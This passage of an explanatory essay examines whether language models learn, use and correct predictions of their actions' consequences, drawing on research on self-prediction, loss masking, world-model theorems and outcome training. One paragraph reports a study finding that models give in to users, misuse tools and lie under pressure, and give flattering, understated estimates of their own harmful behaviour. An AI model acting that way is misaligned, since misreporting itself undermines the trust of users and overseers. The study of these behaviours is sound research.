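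Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant, Qwen3-8B, to predict the replies to its own messages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. The assistant drafted a message, predicted the user's reply, and sometimes revised the draft before sending it. After the conversation, the researchers asked the simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded draft. The assistant learned from all these replies, so its training covered actions it had considered but not taken. Real people could not supply such data, because they reply only to the messages they receive.

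The researchers measured the word overlap between predicted and actual replies on a scale from 0 to 100. With the extra training, the assistant scored 19.7 on mathematics, 43.8 on coding and 35.8 on writing. An otherwise identical assistant that learned only from rewards scored 14.0, 12.8 and 15.8. So a language model can learn action-conditioned prediction of replies, at least when the user is another model from the same family. Zeng and colleagues have not tested it with people, whose replies are probably harder to predict.

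### Predicting its own behaviour

An agent can predict the immediate result of a single action without knowing anything about itself. But the result of a longer course of action depends on what the agent does later, as in the card game. A model of flying to Edmonton, for example, is accurate only if the traveller goes to the gate.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their own hypothetical answers, for example whether the next number they would give in a sequence would be even or odd. Without training on this task, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers also trained models to predict another model from the same examples of its behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself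 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was more capable. They took this as evidence that a model has access to facts about itself that another model can't learn from examples. The method failed for longer outputs, such as stories.

Critics doubted that interpretation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the possibility that a model predicts itself better than it predicts another model because the two differ in training or design, without introspecting. The models also needed special training, so it is unclear whether ordinary models have the ability.

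Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, misusing tools and lying under pressure. Their twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They measured how often models did these things in various situations and how well the results correlated with predictions. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and behaviour rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

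| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
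| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models could roughly predict how AI assistants behave, but they could predict almost nothing about how their own behaviour differed from that of other assistants, even though the differences were large for several behaviours. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model before training.

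These results fit Sutton's description of language models quite well, because what a model says about itself resembles what anyone might say about an AI assistant. They are not evidence that the model predicts the effects of commands badly, since those effects depend on the computer and not on the model's character.

### The tokens that training leaves out

When developers train a language model as an agent, the transcripts contain both the model's actions and the environment's responses. This seems the natural place for a model to learn what its actions bring about. The actions are its own, the outcomes are real, and the context contains everything that the model used to choose. In the usual method, however, only the actions count towards the error that training reduces. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, summarise the usual reinforcement-learning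 objective as

loss = −Σₜ Aₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history, aₜ is the action, and Aₜ is a number based on the reward, positive for attempts that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse. The environment's next response, oₜ₊₁, appears in later histories, but the usual objective leaves out the term that would train the model to predict it, −log π(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). Engineers call this loss masking and use it both in reinforcement learning and in the earlier stage where an agent learns by copying recorded sessions.

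*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, states the rule as "never train on tokens the model didn't write". The reason it gives is sound for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model searches for a fact, reads a correct page and then gives a wrong answer. Aₜ is negative, so without the mask, training would make the page's text less probable after that search, although the page is exactly what the search returned. After a success, training would make the text more probable, even if the text had nothing to do with the success.

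Two experiments with models that use search engines support the rule. In *Search-R1* (2025), masking the retrieved text made training more stable and improved the results. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a model with 3 billion weights averaged 36.07 on seven question sets with the mask and 34.53 without it. But in both experiments the unmasked text went into a loss designed for choosing actions, so they don't show that a separate prediction term would do harm. *What Broke & Why* also applies its rule to learning from recorded sessions, where the argument about rewards doesn't hold.

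With masking, models can become much better at choosing commands without becoming better at predicting what those commands do. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, to train models to carry out tasks on the command line. The success rate of Qwen3-8B on 100 held-out tasks rose from 34.2 to 54.9 per cent. But the trained models' error in predicting the computer's output, measured on 2,168 sessions recorded by a stronger model, barely changed.

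Learning from recorded sessions can even make a model's predictions worse. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 50,000 command-line sessions, in which the computer's output made up about 45 per cent of the text. Models trained to predict only the actions became worse at predicting the output than they had been before the training. Early on, the weight changes that improved the choice of commands also improved predictions of the output. The two kinds of improvement soon became almost independent, and nothing in the training then maintained what the models had learned about consequences in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues, like Shrivastava and colleagues, therefore include the computer's output in the loss.

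Sutton's remark that the next token is "what they should say" describes this stage almost exactly. The model can still learn to predict results indirectly. Its written reasoning counts as part of its action, so if it forecasts a result there and the attempt succeeds, the reward makes similar forecasts more likely. This signal is weak because the reward for the whole attempt does not depend on whether any particular forecast was right. Zeng and colleagues also masked users' messages in reinforcement learning. Their assistants wrote out predictions before every draft they sent, but the ones that learned from rewards alone improved at predicting replies only a little or not at all.

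## Using a prediction to choose, and being corrected by the outcome

An agent can correctly predict what each of its actions would do and still choose badly, because predicting and choosing are separate steps. Dyna's planning step connects them, but a language model's code has no such step. To pass the planning test, the model must use its predictions to choose its actions, and to pass the correction test, its predictions must improve when real results contradict them.

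### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have a transition model, which predicts the results of its actions, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. The paper uses "world model" in this reinforcement-learning sense and distinguishes it from representations of the state.

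The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the fridge, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Given a goal and the history so far, the agent returns one definite action. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

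To see how the recovery works, suppose a lamp is in plain view and its switch works with a probability p that the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter offers the agent a choice of two goals. To achieve the first, the agent must begin by ringing a bell, and the switch must then work at most eight times in ten presses. To achieve the second, the agent must begin by waiting, and the switch must then work more than eight times in ten presses. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, so that action shows which goal the agent is more likely to achieve.

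If p is 0.9, the chance of more than eight successes in ten tries is 0.74, and a competent agent waits. If the experimenter raises the threshold to nine, the chance of exceeding it falls to 0.35, and the agent rings the bell. The agent's choice changes at nine out of ten, so the experimenter can infer that p is near 0.9. With a switch that works half the time, the choice would change at five. The experimenter calculates the estimate, but the information comes from the agent, since the choices of an agent that chose at random would not change consistently at any threshold.

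The error of the recovered probability P̂ has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.45 at depth 2, a bound that is almost useless, and at most 0.045 at depth 101. For an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one (δ = 0.9), the error is still at most 0.042 if the agent performs that well to depth 1,001. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition happens one time in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so a very capable agent might have no information about rare accidents.

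The depth of the goals matters because an agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need these probabilities. Suppose the lamp is off and the goal is for it to be on after the next action. Pressing the switch is the best choice whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten, so we can't learn anything about p from that choice. Richens and colleagues proved that, in general, nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must achieve in one step.

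They also tested the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound doesn't apply, because it requires δ to be below 1 for every goal. But the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives.

### Whether the theorem covers language models

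A language model working as an agent fits the general form, because it takes in an instruction and a history and returns an action. The original theorem doesn't cover it, because it usually can't see the whole state and it picks its words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. For an agent that randomises, δ must be below one half and the guarantee is looser. In the example with P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the limit at depth 101 rises from 0.045 to about 0.085. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

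The remaining assumptions about the environment are harder to meet. On a command line, an agent that deletes a file with no backup can't return to the earlier state, and a shop's customers don't behave the same way every year.

The assumption of competence is a bigger obstacle. High scores on ordinary tasks don't establish competence, because a coding agent can usually run a command, read the error and try something else. It may finish the task without having predicted the result of its first attempt. The agent in the lamp example, by contrast, has to commit itself before it has ever pressed the switch. So the theorem implies that if language models become reliable at long tasks in which they can't repair a wrong first step, they must have a transition model of those environments. For existing models, direct measurements, such as how often they correctly predict a computer's output, are better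 evidence.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that an agent passes the planning test. Richens and colleagues write that it proves a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent with an enormous table of the right action for every goal would meet the theorem's conditions without looking ahead. The theorem also covers only agents that can pursue many different goals, so it doesn't rule out skilled agents with no transition model, such as DQN playing a single Atari game.

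### Planning words and planning outcomes

RAP, which Shibo Hao and colleagues built in 2023, used one language model to propose steps and predict their results. A search program explored many sequences of these steps and chose the most promising one. RAP passes the planning test because a different prediction could lead to a different choice. However, the search program compared the sequences outside the network, and the tasks included stacking blocks and solving mathematics problems, where the rules are known and Sutton would call the work computation.

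A network can also plan without such a program. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model activated the concept "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended the line with "green".

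So the model can represent a word it has not yet reached and choose earlier words to fit it. This counts against the idea that a network trained on the next token looks only one token ahead. But the model writes "rabbit" itself, so it is planning its own actions and doesn't have to predict how a reader or a computer would respond. A comparable experiment on consequences might use a customer-service model choosing between two replies. Researchers would look for representations of how the customer would react to each reply, edit one of those representations, and see whether the model switched to the other reply.

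Giving agents a separate simulator doesn't guarantee that they will use it either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could, at any point, either act for real or try an action in a world model. Many agents were reluctant to use the tool even when it would have improved their foresight, and larger or more capable models were more reluctant. Agents that did use it often misused it. Some simulated only one possible future, some overrode the simulation with their own confident reasoning, and some never compared the alternatives. A strong model may be right to skip the simulator if its own predictions are as good, but it still needs to compare the alternatives, which is the purpose of planning.

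### Correct beliefs and wrong moves

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the October 2026 study of a model in a grid with a key and a door, also compared what the model encoded with what it then did. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, received the whole nine-by-nine grid before every move, and the analysis covered 3,194 moves from 200 runs.

They used probes to estimate b(s), the probability that the model's encoding gives to each state s. They also inferred from the model's own moves how much it seemed to value each state, g(s). If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to, the belief–action gap is

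R = maxₐ′ Σₛ b(s) g(T(s, a′)) − Σₛ b(s) g(T(s, a))

where a is the move the model made. The gap is zero if no other move would have been better, given what the model encoded and seemed to want.

Reasoning before the move cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the encoding of the state did not become more precise. On grid states left out of their training, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The model's moves therefore became more consistent with its encoded state for some reason other than a more precise encoding.

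These numbers have two weaknesses as evidence about planning. First, the estimated values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, while random guessing among four moves would predict 25 per cent. Part of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from poorly estimated values. Second, the researchers supplied T, the rule for what each move does, so a large gap could mean either that the model predicted the results of its moves correctly but ignored them, or that it predicted them wrongly.

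Some of the other measurements avoid the second problem because they use questions about consequences, such as whether a given move would hit a wall. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but then moved in that direction. These are clear cases of a correct prediction that did not affect the choice, although three selected examples don't establish how common such cases are.

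As the model reasoned, its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether it described its current situation correctly. Of 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six of its answers about the situation stayed correct.

The model's written reasoning had much more influence on its choice. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision after the current prompt, the model gave the move from that other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. When they edited the activations to push the model towards a particular move, it made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, the same as after random edits of equal size. Other edits might have worked better, and the study covers one fairly small model in one grid. Its results suggest that a prediction is more likely to affect the choice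 if the model writes it down while reasoning.

### Training models on what their actions cause

If a model doesn't use its predictions well, developers might hope that better predictions would help. Agent training usually leaves the environment's responses out of the loss. Several groups have included them, and by 2026 they had found that their agents acted somewhat better.

Lu and colleagues added a prediction term to ordinary reinforcement learning, using the model's own attempts at a task. Patel had heard from researchers that the naive way of doing this does not work very well, and Lu and colleagues offer an explanation. Many of the words an environment returns, such as product names, identification numbers and random strings, are unpredictable. The usual loss, −log p, pushes up the score of the actual token with a strength of 1 − p. A random product number with a probability of 0.01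 therefore gets a push of 0.99, far more than a word the model nearly predicted. Lu and colleagues use 1 − p as the loss instead, which gives a push of p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the product number. They also ignore words the model already predicts confidently, train only on the results of actions the model was unsure about, and give the prediction term less weight as the model's success rate rises.

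For a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with GRPO, the prediction term raised the success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent in ALFWorld (household chores) and from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent in WebShop (online shopping). For a 7-billion-weight model, the rate rose from 77.6 to 80.6 per cent in ALFWorld and from 66.5 to 70.5 per cent in WebShop. The gains were smaller with a stronger reinforcement-learning method that already reached about 91 per cent in ALFWorld without the term. In question answering with a search engine, the average score of a 3-billion-weight model rose from 43.9 to 44.8 with GRPO and from 41.2 to 44.2 with the stronger method.

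These comparisons are fair in one respect, because the baseline models had also learned from task rewards. But an added loss can change a model in ways unrelated to the content of the predictions. Finding out how much the content matters requires training a model on wrong outcomes.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) starts from RWML, an earlier method that Xiao Yu and colleagues had reported to raise success in ALFWorld from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent. In RWML, the model reads the history and an action and writes a prediction of the environment's response. A second model scores how close the prediction is in meaning to the real response, and this score is the reward, which does not depend on completing a task.

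Che and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights:

- The base model had no further training.
- The true-target model earned rewards for predictions that matched what the environment had really returned.
- The mismatched model went through the same training, but each action was paired with a real response to some other action.
- The coin-flip model earned a random reward, independent of what it wrote and of what the environment did.

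All three trained versions used the same prompt, number of training steps and other settings. Each version attempted every test task 64 times. Another language model judged whether the versions correctly predicted the effects of actions in 1,200 steps that were not in the training data. In one set of ALFWorld tests, the prompt listed the actions available at each step, and in the other the model had to come up with actions itself.

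| Version | Correct predictions | Success on one try, actions listed | Tasks solved within 64 tries, actions listed | Success on one try, no list | Tasks solved within 64 tries, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 0.02% | 1.09% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 8.95% | 52.92% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.52% | 70.80% |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 14.34% | 74.09% |

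The mismatched model predicted much worse than the base model but succeeded three times as often when given one try. Its success rate was less than 3 percentage points below that of the model trained on true outcomes. Without the list of actions, the model with the best predictions did worst of the three trained versions.

Every version did badly in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, but the results followed a similar pattern. True targets raised prediction accuracy from 36.67 to 71.67 per cent, and mismatched targets lowered it to 10.08 per cent. Success on one try was 0.73 per cent for the base model, 1.65 per cent with true targets, 1.14 per cent with mismatched targets and 1.25 per cent with coin flips. Che and colleagues also repeated the ALFWorld comparison with a different method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the outcome. Mismatched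 outcomes lowered prediction accuracy from 59.10 to 43.80 per cent, while success on one try, with the actions listed, fell only from 29.29 to 26.69 per cent.

One example shows how an agent can succeed despite a wrong prediction. The mismatched model had to heat an apple it was holding in front of an open microwave. It predicted that the microwave would not work and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave anyway. The apple heated up, and the model went on to complete the task.

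Training changed the models' behaviour in ways that don't depend on the environment. Even with the list, the base model spent about a quarter of its steps repeating a cycle of the same observations and actions, compared with about 2 per cent for the coin-flip model. The base model failed to carry out any action in 63 per cent of its steps, often because it wrote the command incorrectly or tried something impossible, compared with 19.5 per cent for the coin-flip model. All the trained models also considered alternative actions more often.

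A small model that fails to produce a usable command in most of its steps can gain a lot from almost any extra practice. Much stronger models rarely have this problem, so the audit provides little evidence about them. All the trained versions also made predictions while they practised. Even the mismatched and coin-flip models wrote out what they expected after each action, so the habit of thinking about consequences may have helped them even though their rewards did not favour correct answers. The coin-flip model predicted better than the base model in ALFWorld, but not in ScienceWorld.

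The audit shows that better success after this kind of training is not evidence that the model is using better predictions. Correct predictions may still be useful, though. With the list, the model with true targets was the most reliable on a single try, but its lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. This makes sense if correct predictions help a model choose well the first time, while repeated attempts let a worse predictor find the answer by chance.

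The audited method also never trains the model to compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. Che and colleagues found that the true-target and mismatched models made very different predictions but, after reasoning, chose nearly the same actions. In Dyna, a wrong entry in the table would have changed the choice.

Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a closer connection in models that solve Rubik's cubes. Training a model to predict the true state of the cube made this state easier to read with a probe, and models with more accurate encodings gained more from later reinforcement learning. Each turn of a cube has an exact result, and every mistake affects what has to happen next, so it may be harder to succeed without good predictions there than in ALFWorld, where a model can often find an object by opening one cupboard after another.

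### What a surprise changes

An agent can use a prediction to choose an action even if it never corrects the prediction afterwards. Sutton told Patel that language models make no real predictions because they don't adjust when a reply is unexpected. Whether he is right depends on which stage of a model's training or use he meant, and on what counts as an adjustment.

| Stage | Whose action leads to the outcome | What an unexpected outcome changes | How long the change lasts |
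|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Usually someone else's | The weights | Until later training overwrites it |
| Use, within one context | The model's own | The activations, and so the next predictions | Until the text leaves the context |
| Use, from one conversation to the next | The model's own | Usually nothing in the weights | Not applicable |
| Training on the results of its own actions | The model's own | The weights | Until later training overwrites it |

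In pretraining, the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability change its weights the most. This meets Sutton's requirement that a system adjust in response to surprising outcomes, but not his requirement that it learn from its own actions.

Within a context, a language model acts and then reads the result. Javed, Sutton's co-founder, acknowledged in the Sequoia Capital interview that more context changes the model's state and therefore its next prediction. He doesn't consider this learning, because the model had already learned during training how to respond to such a change. In Sutton's four-part agent, adapting to the context would be part of perception, which updates the state, and the transition model would stay the same.

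This line is hard to draw when the agent is uncertain about how the world works. Suppose a lamp's switch either never fails or fails one time in ten, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It predicts that the next press will work with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the press fails, the agent knows the switch is the unreliable kind and now predicts 0.9 for later presses. The outcome of its own action has changed its predictions, but the rule it uses to update its beliefs is the same. By the definition in terms of inputs and outputs, its model of this switch has improved.

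So a language model that reads an error message and then predicts the next error correctly meets a weak version of Sutton's demand. But the improvement is lost when the context ends, and it is limited by what the fixed weights can already represent. The agent with the lamp could only choose between two kinds of switch, so it could not have learned that a switch worked only on Tuesdays, however many times it pressed it.

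Javed gave the loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are, as an example of a change that he thought needed new weights. People who lose it cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains reorganise because something that had been true for 20 years has stopped being true. A note in a language model's context that a sense had failed would not produce a comparable reorganisation.

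When an interviewer mentioned that assistants build memories of their users and adapt to the context, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." He said it was strange to expect expert-level experience from something that no longer learns. Javed objected to the fact that learning stops when people start to use the model, but not to pretraining or post-training, however extensive.

The statement is too absolute. In the same conversation, the interviewers raised Cursor's Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, and Javed agreed that its weights do change. He thought the weights of Cursor's Composer model changed too, and he called both examples of continual learning. As he understood it, the company collects data from thousands or millions of users and then updates the model in one batch. He considered this inefficient because one person can't teach their own copy something specific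 without competing with everyone else's data.

Updating a model after every event is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one new example damages what the network already knew. Training on large batches from many users reduces the damage. Sutton thinks the problem is "totally curable" and proposed two changes. The first is for the system to learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The second, which his group implemented in an algorithm called continual backprop, is for the network to keep adding units with random weights while training determines which are useful. Javed said that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model. They would have to train one from the beginning, so that it learned how to learn while it learned everything else.

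*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes a different kind of exception. An open model with 27 billion weights had access to its own weights and graded answers, and could run itself. It worked out why it was failing and edited the weights directly, without the usual training procedure. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 points. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, restoring it to more than 80 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks. Smaller models in the same family made no edits or damaged themselves. So a language model can change its weights in response to its own mistakes. But the grades corrected its answers, not its predictions of the consequences of actions, and models in ordinary use don't edit their own weights.

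Of the four stages in the table, training on the results of the model's own actions comes closest to Sutton's full demand. In Lu and colleagues' method, the model takes an action, the environment responds, and training updates the weights using the gap between the response and the model's prediction. The true-target version in Che and colleagues' audit is slightly further from Sutton's demand because it learned from a different model's actions. Both models stop learning when training ends, whereas Sutton wants the agent to keep learning for as long as it acts.

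Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that more surprise should not always mean more learning. Their method deliberately weakens the effect of the least expected words, because many of these are product numbers and other noise. An agent that learned the most from its worst predictions would spend much of its effort on things it could never predict. A continual learner of the sort Sutton wants would have to separate such noise from useful surprises without engineers adjusting the loss for each environment.

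### Learning a model and then planning with it

Sutton also complained in the 2026 interview that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. This complaint combines the two tests. MuZero and Dreamer are counterexamples.

MuZero learned a function that takes its internal encoding of a position and a possible move and returns the next encoding and the reward. It searched with this function to choose moves, and the results of its games corrected the function. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned from images how its encoding of the scene would change with each action. It then trained its policy on sequences generated with this model, which is very close to what Dyna does. A later version learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples.

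Javed limited Sutton's claim to "self-discovered abstractions" to exclude models that predict the next second or millisecond, because people think in much larger steps. MuZero and Dreamer learn their own encoding of the state, but they plan in single moves or short time steps that the game provides. The qualification is therefore right if it refers to abstract actions.

Language models have the opposite strength, because they can consider flying to Edmonton as easily as turning left. RAP planned with a model learned from text, which makes it another counterexample to Sutton's literal claim. But people invented abstractions like flying to Edmonton and wrote them down. In Sutton's OaK design, as 胡 reports from his July 2026 talk, the agent would set its own subproblems. For each important feature of its state, it would learn a skill for bringing that feature about, and then plan with those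 skills. Sutton admitted that he can't build the whole design yet. Javed's example of what it should achieve was the elite athlete, who divides a movement into parts that few other people can name and that the athlete sometimes can't name either.
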